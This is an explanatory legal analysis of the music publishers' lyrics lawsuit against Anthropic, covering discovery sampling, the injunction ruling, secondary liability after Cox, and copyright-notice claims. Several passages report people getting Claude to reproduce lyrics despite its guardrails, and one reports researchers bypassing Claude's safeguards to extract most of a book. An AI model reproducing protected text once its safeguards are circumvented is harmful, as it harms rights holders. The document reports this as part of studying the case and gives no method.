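Anthropic proposed a margin of 25% and the publishers wanted 5%. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), van Keulen chose about 11.3%, which gives a sample of 5 million pairs, each consisting of a user's prompt and Claude's answer. The formula shows what was at stake in the choice:

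| | Margin of error | Pairs required | Lyric-related pairs expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 25% | about 1 million | about 61 |
| Court's order | 11.3% | 5 million | about 300 |
| Publishers' proposal | 5% | about 25.6 million | about 1,540 |

Even 5 million pairs would probably contain only about 300 that concerned lyrics. Many of those would be harmless, such as questions about what a song means. If Claude had reproduced protected lyrics in 15 of them, the margin of error on that number would be about 50% either way. The sample can therefore give a fair estimate of how often people ask Claude about lyrics, but only a rough estimate of how often Claude reproduces protected lyrics.

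Half of the sample came from 22 September to 18 October 2023, the 27 days ending on the day the publishers sued. The other half came from the following five months, to 22 March 2024. Equal halves make it easier to compare Claude before and after the lawsuit. But simply combining the halves gives too much weight to the earlier period, when the guardrails were presumably weaker.

The sample's dates are a bigger limitation. *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* (Kaplan, 2024), a sworn statement by Anthropic's chief science officer, dates the release of the Claude 3 models to 4 March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20 June. The sample therefore includes less than three weeks of Claude 3 and nothing from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ends nine months before the parties signed the agreement, so it cannot show whether Anthropic has since kept its promise not to weaken the guardrails.

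A low rate can also add up to many reproduced lyrics. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude handles 10 million exchanges a day, 600 of them are requests for lyrics, and the guardrails stop 99% of those requests. Claude would still reproduce lyrics six times a day, or about 2,200 times a year.

Anthropic also produced about 15,000 pairs found by searching the same six months for titles and lyrics of the songs in the case. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers said they would rely on records in this set that show other users getting their lyrics. At the start of the case, Anthropic could argue that the publishers had no evidence of anyone but their own agents doing so. The set is useful for finding examples, but it is not a random sample, so it cannot be used to estimate how often Claude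 reproduces lyrics. A record could match the search even if Claude had refused the request.

The publishers did not get the names of the users who had these conversations. Eslinger (2025), in *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case*, reported that the court was not persuaded that the lawsuit required users' personal information. Without names, it is harder to tell ordinary users' requests from those of the publishers' investigators, which may appear in the same records.

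### The citation that Claude got wrong

In the dispute over sample size, Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, submitted a declaration supporting the smaller sample. At a hearing on 13 May 2025, the publishers told van Keulen that the declaration cited an article that did not exist, and that its supposed authors had never worked together.

The article existed, and the link in the declaration led to it. Anthropic's lawyers had found it with a Google search and used Claude to format the reference, but Claude supplied a false title and false authors. This is in a sense the opposite of memorisation, because the model had not stored the correct details well enough to reproduce them and generated plausible ones instead. A lawyer checked the citations by hand and missed the error, which an associate at Anthropic's law firm called an "honest citation mistake" (Fortune, 2025).

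Van Keulen called it "a plain and simple AI hallucination", though less serious than it had first appeared, because a person had found a real source. She struck the paragraph with the citation and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of Chen's whole declaration, which was a factor in her conclusion. Both sides' experts had accepted that any margin of error from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid, and she chose one near the lower end, which favoured the publishers. The citation error brought Anthropic some bad publicity and may have led to a larger sample, but it had no bearing on whether Claude reproduces lyrics.

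### How many times did the publishers try?

Anthropic wanted to know how many requests had failed before the publishers got the answers they showed the court. By May 2025, the publishers had produced 4,659 records from their investigation and said these were all the records they had relied on. They withheld the rest as work product, material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit and that the other side usually cannot demand.

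The missing number could change how a judge or jury reads the result of 499 out of 499, because a system that nearly always refused could produce the same total as one that nearly always gave out lyrics. Suppose Claude refused 95% of requests and an investigator asked for each song 200 times. The chance of never getting a particular song would be 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000, so the investigator would very probably end up with all 499. Nothing public suggests that the publishers' team made requests on this scale.

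In May 2025, Van Keulen rejected Anthropic's first request as too broad but left Anthropic free to submit narrower ones. On 12 October she ruled that the publishers could not present their successes as proof that the guardrails failed while hiding every attempt the guardrails had stopped. She ordered them to count their own prompts in the 5 million pairs and say how many had produced lyrics and how many had not. Anthropic then asked for the same counts for the set of 15,000.

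The publishers objected that those numbers would mislead because the 15,000 records came from a targeted search. They also objected that Anthropic might use the numbers to identify the publishers' undisclosed prompts. The first objection was partly reasonable, but it was more a reason to explain the numbers in court than to withhold them. If all 4,659 of the disclosed records had fallen within the six months and matched the search, the publishers' own tests would have made up nearly a third of the 15,000. Van Keulen ordered the counts, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025) reported on 4 November, but did not let Anthropic question witnesses about them.

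Anthropic still wanted the prompts themselves. *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data* (Atkins, 2025) reported that at a hearing on 16 December, the publishers called this an overbroad third attempt to get protected material. Two days later, van Keulen largely sided with Anthropic. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) quotes her order that the publishers produce "all (i.e., negative as well as positive) prompts and outputs" from their investigation after filing suit. For their investigation before the suit, they had to give only the total number of prompts.

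She ruled this way because the publishers planned to call witnesses who would describe getting lyrics out of Claude despite its guardrails. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026), she wrote that Anthropic "must be able to effectively cross-examine" such a witness, including on whether ordinary users would have typed the same prompts. The blog called the ruling a "huge victory for Anthropic" and also noted that success with 1% of prompts means something different from success with 100%.

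That is right about frequency, but however many attempts failed, the guardrails did not stop the ones that succeeded. The investigators' failure rate may also differ from the public's, because the public asks different questions and usually gives up sooner. The randomly chosen conversations are better evidence of ordinary use, despite their age, and the investigators' records are better evidence of what the guardrails could withstand.

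### What research shows about memorisation

In August 2023, two months before the lawsuit, an internal Anthropic memo stated that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT", according to the publishers' motion. Research since then suggests that how much models memorise varies greatly from one text to another. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

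Those results concern books, but popular songs are much shorter and more widely copied, so they are probably no harder to memorise. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on lyrics in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *Sony Music and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over song lyrics*, the court held that memorising lyrics inside a model amounts to reproducing them.

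In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied commercial systems, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about two months after signing the agreement. They recovered 95.8% of one book from Claude almost word for word, but only after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered more than two-thirds of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 without having to bypass safeguards.

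The comparison suggests that Claude's safeguards made the text harder to extract. But Anthropic had not removed the book from the model's parameters, so a change to the guardrails could expose text that the model could already reproduce. The experiment did not test lyrics, and it measured what determined researchers could extract, which is likely to be far more than an ordinary user would receive by accident.

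### Complaints under the agreement

The publishers' notices to Anthropic under the agreement, and Anthropic's replies, could provide more recent evidence than the court-ordered sample, including dates, prompts and explanations from Anthropic's engineers. No such notice appears to be publicly known.

The publishers may have sent notices without the public knowing, because the agreement lets the two sides exchange notices and replies privately. A dispute would normally become visible only if the publishers asked Judge Lee to step in. They may also have saved their examples for the lawsuit, where they could win damages.

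## Why did the court refuse to stop Anthropic from training on lyrics?

Judge Lee refused because the publishers had not shown that training alone was causing them harm that money could not compensate for. She also thought the ban they wanted was too vague to enforce. In her 13-page order of 25 March 2025, she did not decide whether training on lyrics is lawful.

The agreement had resolved the request about Claude's answers, so only the request about training remained. *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, an analysis by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, quotes the publishers' proposed order. The order would have barred Anthropic from using the publishers' lyrics, or portions of them, "for future training of Anthropic's AI models" without their written permission.

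### Why irreparable harm decided the motion

Judge Lee ruled on only one of the four things a plaintiff must show to get a preliminary injunction. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), she found that the publishers had failed to show irreparable harm and declined to address the rest. That failure was enough to defeat the motion, so she did not have to rule on fair use, which bears on whether the publishers would probably win.

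Many courts once presumed irreparable harm if a copyright owner showed that infringement was likely. In Tennessee, the publishers had suggested that they could still benefit from this presumption. Anthropic replied that the Supreme Court's more recent decisions on injunctions had ended it, and cited a ruling to that effect by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in California. Without the presumption, the publishers needed evidence of irreparable harm, even if their infringement case was strong.

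Anthropic also argued that the publishers' own conduct showed no urgency. Complete Music Update's *Using lyrics without permission has not caused any "irreparable harm"* (2024) reported Anthropic's point that nobody else had asked for a preliminary injunction in roughly two dozen AI copyright suits. This is weak evidence about these publishers' losses, because other plaintiffs may have wanted to avoid the expense. But it is harder to dismiss the fact that one of them, Universal's own record company, was suing the AI music generators Suno and Udio without asking for such an injunction.

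### A ban on an unknown number of songs

Judge Lee spent the first 90 minutes of the November 2024 hearing on the scope of the injunction, according to an attendee's account, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee holds marathon hearing* (2024). She wanted to know whether it would cover hundreds of thousands of songs or millions. She also worried that the publishers were asking for a mandatory injunction, which makes a party take some new action. Judges grant these even more reluctantly than orders to leave things as they are.

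The publishers' lawyers confirmed that the ban would extend beyond the 500 listed songs to "all of the publishers' works", as Silicon Republic's *Anthropic wins against music publishers with rejected injunction* (2025) reported. They could not say how many works that included. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) quotes Judge Lee calling the request "elusive and poorly defined".

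To comply with the proposed ban, Anthropic would have had to recognise every covered song before training began, and the catalogue grew whenever a publisher bought more songs. The words "portions of lyrics" made this harder, because even a concert review that quoted two lines of a chorus might have fallen under the ban.

Anthropic said that excluding an "undefined amount of unknown material" would be "virtually impossible". That is plausible for the whole catalogue but much less so for the 500 listed songs, because Anthropic turned out to have a collection of their lyrics that it could have checked its training data against. A ban limited to those songs would therefore have answered much of Judge Lee's objection about scope, but the evidence of harm would still have been missing.

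The agreement covers the same uncounted catalogue but avoids this difficulty because the publishers have to point out each failure. Under a training ban, Anthropic would have had to find the songs itself, and missing any of them could have violated a court order.

Judge Lee also worried about ownership. MLex's *Anthropic defeats US preliminary injunction motion from music publishers* (2025) quotes her remark that the undefined relief "casts a long shadow over Publishers' request". She wrote that she could not freely issue an order covering works the publishers might not have shown to be theirs. Anthropic had made a similar point in Tennessee, where it said the publishers had not established that they had registered the unlisted songs, which an owner must generally do before suing.

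The publishers tried to narrow the request by saying that they were not asking Anthropic to retrain existing models or withdraw them from sale, and that the ban would not apply to models already under development. These concessions made the ban cheaper to obey but weakened the case for urgency, because the remaining harm would come from models that Anthropic had not yet begun to train. At the hearing, Anthropic argued that such models posed no imminent injury. Anthropic might still have had to rebuild its training data, even if it never retrained an old model, and Judge Lee was concerned about the unforeseeable cost of doing so.

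### Harm to reputation

Judge Lee accepted that the damage to reputation and goodwill the publishers feared could be irreparable, if the evidence supported it. Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, quotes the order at length and shows how the judge then dealt with the publishers' examples.

The publishers argued that Claude harmed their reputations by reproducing lyrics without naming them or the songwriters, and by mixing lyrics with other text, sometimes in ways the songwriter would never have licensed. Both complaints concerned Claude's answers, and the agreement had already "addressed and resolved" that part of the motion. The publishers still had to show that training would harm their reputations even if no user ever saw a lyric.

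That is difficult because listeners do not see a model's training data and are unlikely to think less of a songwriter whose lyrics are in it. Anthropic had called training "a back-end technological process invisible to the public". The publishers submitted signed declarations describing the use of their works as "enormously damaging". Judge Lee found the declarations largely repetitive and wrote that none explained how or why training had caused or would cause such damage.

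The judge acknowledged that artists value control over their work. But all infringement involves some loss of control, so if that loss justified an injunction on this evidence, every copyright owner with a good case would be entitled to one. The Ninth Circuit had already rejected that result.

The publishers probably would not have won a ban on training even if they had not signed the agreement. The agreement removed much of the harm they could have pointed to, including missing credits and garbled lyrics. But Judge Lee could have dealt with those harms by ordering Anthropic to keep its guardrails, a much milder measure than a ban. To justify a ban, the publishers would have needed to show that guardrails could not prevent them. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, their lawyers had told her that the current guardrails were fine and that they were worried about later versions.

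### Harm to existing licences

The publishers also said that training on their lyrics reduced what they could earn from licences. Judge Lee found no evidence that training had lowered fees in the existing market, where lyric websites and the intermediaries that supply them pay for licences. The publishers had not identified any deal they had lost or had to renegotiate on worse terms.

She added that these licensees "provide entirely different services and do not compete with Claude". On its own, that claim is debatable, since someone who gets a song's lyrics from Claude doesn't need to look them up on a licensed site. But that loss of visitors, too, comes from Claude's answers, not from training alone.

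The publishers had faced a related objection in Tennessee. Their economic expert, Michael Smith, predicted that Claude's answers would push licence fees down, but according to Anthropic he did not say that fees had fallen since Claude's release. Anthropic also cited *ABKCO Music v. Sagan*, a 2022 appeal in which music publishers said their relations with licensees had been damaged. That court refused them an injunction because they could "be made whole with cash". ABKCO, the lead plaintiff in that case, is one of the eight publishers suing Anthropic.

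### Harm to the market for AI training licences

The publishers also made a more ambitious argument about a market that was still forming. They said that if Anthropic could use lyrics for free while the case went on, the practice would become entrenched and "permanently undermine" their leverage with other AI developers.

The RIAA, which is the main association of American record companies, and eight other trade groups supported the publishers in *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2024), filed that August. They argued that Anthropic should license copyrighted works as its competitors did. The deals they cited included OpenAI's with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, News Corp, Reddit and Shutterstock. They also cited a report that YouTube was seeking agreements on AI music with the major record labels.

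Judge Lee drew the opposite conclusion from such evidence. She noted that the publishers' own evidence showed the market had "grown over the course of this lawsuit rather than diminished", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. This growth suggested that Anthropic's conduct had not damaged the market. Also, if other developers were buying licences, "any harm arising from the emerging AI licensing market would be compensable", because a court could award money for it.

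The publishers needed deals to show that their market existed, but each deal also made it easier to put a price on their loss. They might still have succeeded with evidence of harm to their own negotiations, such as a developer that broke off talks because Anthropic was paying nothing. But according to TorrentFreak, Judge Lee wrote that the declarations failed "to provide details or specifics" about any effect on the publishers' ability to negotiate.

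The growth of the market is limited evidence that the publishers were not harmed. The deals with OpenAI were for news, images and forum posts, not lyrics, and the market might have grown faster otherwise. But the publishers had to prove harm, so Anthropic did not need to show that the market for lyrics was healthy.

A loss can also be easy to express in dollars but hard to prove. Suppose Anthropic's example halves the price of a training licence from $200 to $100 a song, and five other developers each license 500 songs. The publishers lose 5 × 500 × $100 = $250,000, but they would struggle to show that Anthropic caused the price to fall. Anthropic argued in Tennessee that statutory damages exist for losses like this. Even the minimum award for 500 songs, $375,000, would cover the $250,000.

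That answer works less well for the rest of the catalogue. Statutory damages would cover only the songs in the lawsuit, but lower prices could affect millions of others. Anthropic could also train another model on the same 500 songs without raising the maximum statutory damages. The publishers could instead claim their actual losses and Anthropic's profits, but they would have to prove them. These weaknesses in a remedy of money alone don't make up for the lack of evidence that prices had fallen.

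### Why she left fair use open

If training on lyrics is fair use, Anthropic needs no licence, and the publishers have no right to the fees they say they are losing. Judge Lee could protect a market for training licences only by assuming that developers had to buy them. She called the legality of training "an open question" and refused an injunction based on licensing rights that no court had yet established.

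The publishers had urged courts to treat copyrighted works in new technology markets "with caution and care". Judge Lee did not disagree, but she thought caution was a reason to wait. At the November hearing, both sides had treated fair use as a fairly easy question. Anthropic cited, among other cases, one about the copying of video game code. The publishers relied on the case against the file-sharing service Napster and on a 2023 Supreme Court decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation over Warhol's use of a photograph. Judge Lee described the question as novel and did not seem convinced that the Warhol decision settled it.

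### What the ruling left for later

In a joint statement to Music Business Worldwide, the publishers called the ruling narrow and said they remained "very confident" in their wider case. They correctly noted that Judge Lee had not decided fair use, but they gave an incomplete account of her reasons when they said she had refused the ban only because money could compensate them. She had also found the ban unmanageable and the evidence of harm inadequate, and her point about money applied even if they had proved harm to the market. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) simplifies her reasons in a similar way. A spokesperson said Anthropic was pleased that she had rejected a "disruptive and amorphous request" (Claims Journal, 2025).

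The ruling let Anthropic keep training on the publishers' lyrics while the first case continued, though it might have to pay for this later. The publishers can still ask for a permanent injunction if they win. They would again have to show irreparable harm, but could use evidence gathered since. On the day of the ruling, Magistrate Judge van Keulen made some of that evidence easier to find. The publishers wanted Anthropic to search its records for any conversation that contained both a song's title and the word "lyrics", while Anthropic wanted only those where the two appeared within five words of each other. She set the distance at 20 words.

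Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, advises, based on the order, that plaintiffs may find it easier to obtain guardrails than a broad order to "stop training". That fits this case, although the publishers obtained the guardrails by agreement.

Judge Lee returned to the question of fair use on 21 October 2026, with the much fuller record that Anthropic had asked for in 2024. She heard arguments but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). At the second hearing, nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", Law360 reported.

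## Who is responsible when Claude reproduces a lyric?

No court has yet decided who is responsible when a user asks Claude for a protected lyric and gets it. Anthropic may have made the copy itself, which would make it a direct infringer even if it did not know about the request or want Claude to answer it. Or the user may have made the copy, using Claude as a tool. The publishers could then recover from Anthropic for that answer only under the rules on secondary liability.

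Fair use is a separate defence that concerns whether the copying was lawful, not who did it. Users play no part in training, so there is no doubt about who made the copies used in it.

In the first case, the publishers now rely only on the argument that Anthropic itself makes the copy. Their four claims fared as follows:

| Claim | 26 March 2025 | 6 October 2025 | Since spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
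| Direct infringement | Not contested at this stage | Not contested at this stage | Argued in October 2026 |
| Contributory infringement | Dismissed, could be amended | Allowed to proceed | Withdrawn |
| Vicarious infringement | Dismissed, could be amended | Allowed to proceed | Withdrawn |
| Copyright management information | Dismissed, could be amended | Allowed to proceed | Argued in October 2026 |

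### The dismissal of March 2025

Judge Lee dismissed three of the publishers' four claims the day after she refused to ban training on the lyrics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) described these as the bulk of the claims, which is numerically correct. But the remaining claim, direct infringement, covered both training and Claude's answers. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss it, as TorrentFreak pointed out. The dismissal did not reduce the number of songs at issue, so the publishers could still seek the same maximum damages for infringement.

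A company can be secondarily liable only if somebody else has infringed. The publishers could show what Claude had given their own investigators, but they knew little about other users. According to Loeb & Loeb, Judge Lee found it was not enough to allege that unidentified users might ask Claude for lyrics. The investigators' requests were weak evidence of infringement, because a copyright owner who hires someone to request a lyric has arguably permitted the copying.

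Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that the contributory claim also failed because the publishers had not alleged specifically enough that Anthropic knew about its users' infringement. The vicarious claim failed only for lack of an infringing user, since vicarious liability does not require knowledge and Judge Lee accepted that the publishers had adequately alleged a financial benefit to Anthropic.

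### How the guardrails became evidence against Anthropic

The publishers filed an amended complaint on 25 April 2025. Anthropic again asked Judge Lee, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, to dismiss the three claims. She refused on 6 October in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025).

This time Anthropic disputed only the knowledge element of contributory infringement. Under the Ninth Circuit's test at the time, the operator of a computer system could be liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available, could take simple measures to prevent further damage, and kept providing access. The publishers offered five reasons to infer that Anthropic knew, and Judge Lee found one of them, the guardrails, sufficient.

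The publishers alleged that Anthropic adopted its early guardrails after detecting particular instances of infringement, and that it collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including lyrics, to improve those guardrails. They also alleged that Anthropic learned of a user's request whenever the request triggered a guardrail. They said that Anthropic studied how users tried to get around the guardrails and identified cases where the guardrails failed.

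The last allegation matters most because only a record of a filter's failure could show Anthropic that a user had obtained a lyric. When a filter blocks a lyric, it may record the request, but the user hasn't received the words. Even a record of a failure is weak evidence that the company knew if no employee read it. Anthropic said the allegations were untrue, but a judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim must assume that the plaintiff's specific factual allegations are true. Judge Lee noted that Anthropic could dispute them later.

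Her reasoning put Anthropic in an awkward position, because the publishers were now using the guardrails that the agreement required it to maintain as evidence of what it knew. A developer that monitored nothing might find it easier to deny knowledge, although courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Anthropic contested only one part of the vicarious infringement claim, whether it had a direct financial interest in users' infringement. Judge Lee had already ruled against it on that point, and Anthropic repeated the argument mainly to preserve it for an appeal. The publishers alleged that Anthropic earned money whenever a customer of its API, the paid service that lets other companies' software use Claude, requested lyrics, and again when Claude supplied them. If Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens, a 300-token lyric would bring in less than half a cent, but the payment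 would still be directly connected to the copy.

The publishers also said that lyrics helped attract customers to Claude. That would have been harder to prove at trial because users rarely ask about lyrics.

### What the Supreme Court changed

The contributory claim had been back in the case for less than six months when the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over its subscribers' illegal file sharing. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of this linked to its subscribers. Cox had sent warnings and suspended service, but the music companies said it had not done enough. A lower court's ruling had exposed Cox to nearly $1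 billion in damages.

The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the central rule, that a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

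If Anthropic learned that users could get lyrics from Claude by mentioning a karaoke party, and did nothing for a month, the publishers could have based a contributory claim on that knowledge and delay under the Ninth Circuit's earlier test. After *Cox*, they would also have to show that Anthropic had encouraged infringement or built a service for it. Even imperfect guardrails are evidence against such an intention. The whole service would also be hard to describe as tailored to copying songs, since people use Claude for programming, research and much else.

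The publishers had some evidence about purpose, including fine-tuning data that allegedly rewarded accurate lyrics. But this evidence is at least as useful for showing that Anthropic itself copies the lyrics, which was the claim they kept.

The justices agreed on the outcome but not on all of the reasoning. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a notice from an American association of intellectual property lawyers, reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor wanted to keep liability for those who materially contribute to infringement. Her view would have given the publishers more room to argue for liability, but Judge Lee must follow the majority's rule.

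Lawyers describe the reach of *Cox* differently. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* states that secondary liability in general now requires proof of intent, and mentions possible implications for generative AI. Morrison Foerster and AIPLA describe a rule about contributory infringement. Vicarious infringement traditionally depends on control and profit, so it is less clear that *Cox* weakened that claim.

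### The withdrawal of the secondary claims

On 19 April 2026, the publishers told Anthropic they would not pursue either secondary claim in the first case. They filed a notice the next day, when Anthropic's motion for summary judgment was due. Chat GPT Is Eating the World called the timing "stunning" in *On same day Anthropic's summary judgment motion is due*. It suggested *Cox* as a possible reason, but noted that the decision was already almost four weeks old.

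*Cox* is a good explanation for dropping the contributory claim. The publishers may have dropped the vicarious claim partly for consistency. Secondary liability required them to show that users were infringing, while their main argument was that Anthropic made the copies. Dropping both claims removed that tension and avoided a possible defeat, without reducing the maximum damages for infringement if the direct claim succeeded.

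Anthropic did not accept the publishers' terms for the dismissal. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic asked Judge Lee for judgment on the claims the publishers were trying to drop. The likely advantage was a ruling the company could cite in other lawsuits. Another court or music company could not tell from a withdrawal, even one with prejudice, whether the claims had merit.

Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California addressed the disagreement in an order on 24 April. The order explained that Rule 41 of the federal rules, which governs voluntary dismissal, applies to whole lawsuits and not to individual claims, so the publishers' notice could not remove the two claims by itself. By 15 May, either the parties had to agree on a withdrawal with prejudice or the publishers had to ask for permission to amend their complaint. Any agreement also had to confirm that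 the withdrawal disposed of Anthropic's request for judgment on those claims.

The judge paused most proceedings for about 90 days in three related lawsuits against Anthropic, two from the publishers and one that the music company BMG had filed in March. She did so partly because of the attempted withdrawal and partly to allow time to coordinate the cases, which involved overlapping songs and legal questions. The summary judgment hearing moved from 15 July to 21 October. She refused Anthropic's request to pause the second case indefinitely because she thought doing so would probably delay an overall resolution.

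The second case included its own vicarious claim, with what Judge Lee called "nearly verbatim allegations", and she told the parties to discuss withdrawing it with prejudice too. The two withdrawals apparently ended on different terms, which explains why descriptions of them conflict. Wieduwilt reports in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling* that the publishers gave up both secondary claims in the first case with prejudice, while Judge Lee approved the withdrawal of the vicarious claim in the second case without prejudice.

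The court papers from April support only part of that account. Concord Music Group's notice confirms that the publishers offered to drop the first case's claims with prejudice, and they later filed a complaint without those claims. For the second case, Judge Lee's April order shows what she asked the parties to discuss but not what they agreed to. If Wieduwilt is right, the publishers could still try to revive vicarious liability for the more than 20,000 songs in the second case, but not for the 499 in the first.

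A contributory claim remains in the second case, alleging that Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann directed employees to torrent pirated works, meaning to download them through a file-sharing network. The claim concerns those downloads, so it does not depend on users' requests for lyrics.

### Who makes the copy?

With the secondary claims gone, the publishers in the first case can win damages for Claude's answers only by showing that Anthropic makes the copies. The Ninth Circuit requires "volitional conduct" for direct liability. This test is mainly about causation rather than intention, and separates those who do the copying from those who merely run a system that others use to copy.

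Concord Music Group's March 2026 brief relies on *VHT v. Zillow*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision about photographs on a property website. Under that decision, a defendant can satisfy the test by exercising control, by selecting material for upload, download, transmission or storage, or by instigating the copying, storage or distribution.

Anthropic says the person who prompts Claude supplies the volitional conduct. If a customer at a photocopying shop puts a songbook on the glass and presses the button, the customer makes the copy, although the shop owns the machine and charges for the paper. Likewise, a Claude user who requests the lyrics of a named song chooses the song and starts the process, and nobody at Anthropic has to do anything at that moment.

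Claude differs from a photocopier because the photocopier's customer brings the book, while Claude's user may supply only a title and get the words from a model that Anthropic trained on copies of the lyric. The publishers argue that Anthropic selected the training data, stored it on its servers, and caused Claude to distribute the lyrics. They also cite *Atari v. Redbubble*, in which a California federal court held in 2021 that automated steps could still be Redbubble's own acts because it had designed the software to carry them out for its financial benefit.

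Anthropic gave a partial answer in its reply of September 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), the company said that lyrics were a tiny fraction of the public web text it had gathered. If so, Anthropic chose a collection of web pages, which is different from choosing to give a particular lyric to a particular user. A judge would have to decide whether that choice is connected closely enough to Claude's output to make Anthropic responsible.

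The strength of each side's position also depends on what the user asked for. A user who types the title of a song and asks for all the words can reasonably be said to have caused the copying. It would be odd to say the same of a user who asks for an original song about a breakup and receives a verse from an existing one, which they may not recognise. The publishers warned in their brief that Anthropic's theory would penalise such users for infringement they had not requested or controlled.

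But the publishers' evidence for all 499 songs comes from direct requests. They describe only dozens of indirect requests and requests for derivative works, where their argument about causation is strongest. The categories of output that Judge Lee asked about in October 2026 could therefore matter for causation as well as for fair use.

The question is harder when the user is an investigator working for the publishers. If that user makes the copy, Anthropic can argue that the copyright owners consented to it. The publishers answer that courts accept copies delivered to a plaintiff's investigator as proof of infringement, and they cite one case about a streaming device and another about performances at the defendants' premises. Such evidence helps the publishers much more if Anthropic makes the copy and the investigator only receives it than if the investigator makes it, so a court must decide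 who makes the copy before it can settle the objection.

In August 2026, the publishers used the guardrails in a new argument. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarises their argument that the guardrails show Anthropic controls Claude's output and therefore acts with volition. The guardrails do show some control, since Anthropic can stop Claude from giving some answers, but being able to prevent a copy is different from making one. That ability is closer to the test for vicarious liability, a claim the publishers had already abandoned in the first case.

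If Judge Lee or a jury accepts Anthropic's account of causation, the publishers have no secondary claim to fall back on in the first case. They could still win damages for training, because Anthropic admits copying the lyrics for that purpose and defends the copying as fair use.

### The claim about missing credits

The fourth claim concerns copyright management information. Federal law forbids intentionally removing it without permission, and distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed it. In either case, the defendant is liable only if they also knew, or had reason to know, that the act would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. A web designer who crops out a photographer's name just to make a picture fit would not automatically break the rule.

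In March 2025, Judge Lee found the publishers' allegations about removal and knowledge too general. The amended complaint added an account of how Anthropic cleaned web pages before training. Developers use software to extract a page's main text and discard menus, advertisements and other clutter. The publishers alleged that Anthropic's co-founders considered two such tools, jusText and Newspaper. On a test page, jusText kept the footnotes, the copyright owner's name and a "© 2019" notice, while Newspaper removed them all. The co-founders allegedly considered this an improvement, and Anthropic chose Newspaper.

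Judge Lee found the publishers' claim about the removal of copyright notices plausible. Some of Anthropic's co-founders allegedly knew that models memorise and repeat large amounts of text, which would have given them reason to know that removing the notices from the training data would help conceal Anthropic's own copying. Anthropic had argued that the publishers had shown at most that it wanted the notices removed, not why. A developer also has an innocent reason to remove page footers, whether or not they contain copyright notices, because a model trained on millions of footers may start producing them.

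The claim outlasted the secondary claims because she focused on Anthropic's own infringement, so the publishers did not need to prove that users infringed. They still need to show some infringement that was concealed by leaving the information out. If training is fair use and users are responsible for the answers, very little of the claim would be left.

A ruling in another AI case has since made the claim harder to win. On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of similar claims about an AI coding model in *Doe v. GitHub*. Anthropic told Judge Lee about the decision the next day. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the BMG case, described the ruling as finding that a model's outputs are new works, so nobody has removed any information from them.

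That reasoning fits an original answer better than a word-for-word lyric, which is difficult to call a new work. It also does not obviously cover any credits that Anthropic's software removed before training. Anthropic says the publishers have not shown that any were removed. In the second case, it has also argued that the rule protects only information attached to a complete work, according to Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic says the complete work here is the full composition, which the publishers do not allege it ever had. On that view, a company that never had the music could remove the songwriter's name from an entire lyric without breaking the rule.

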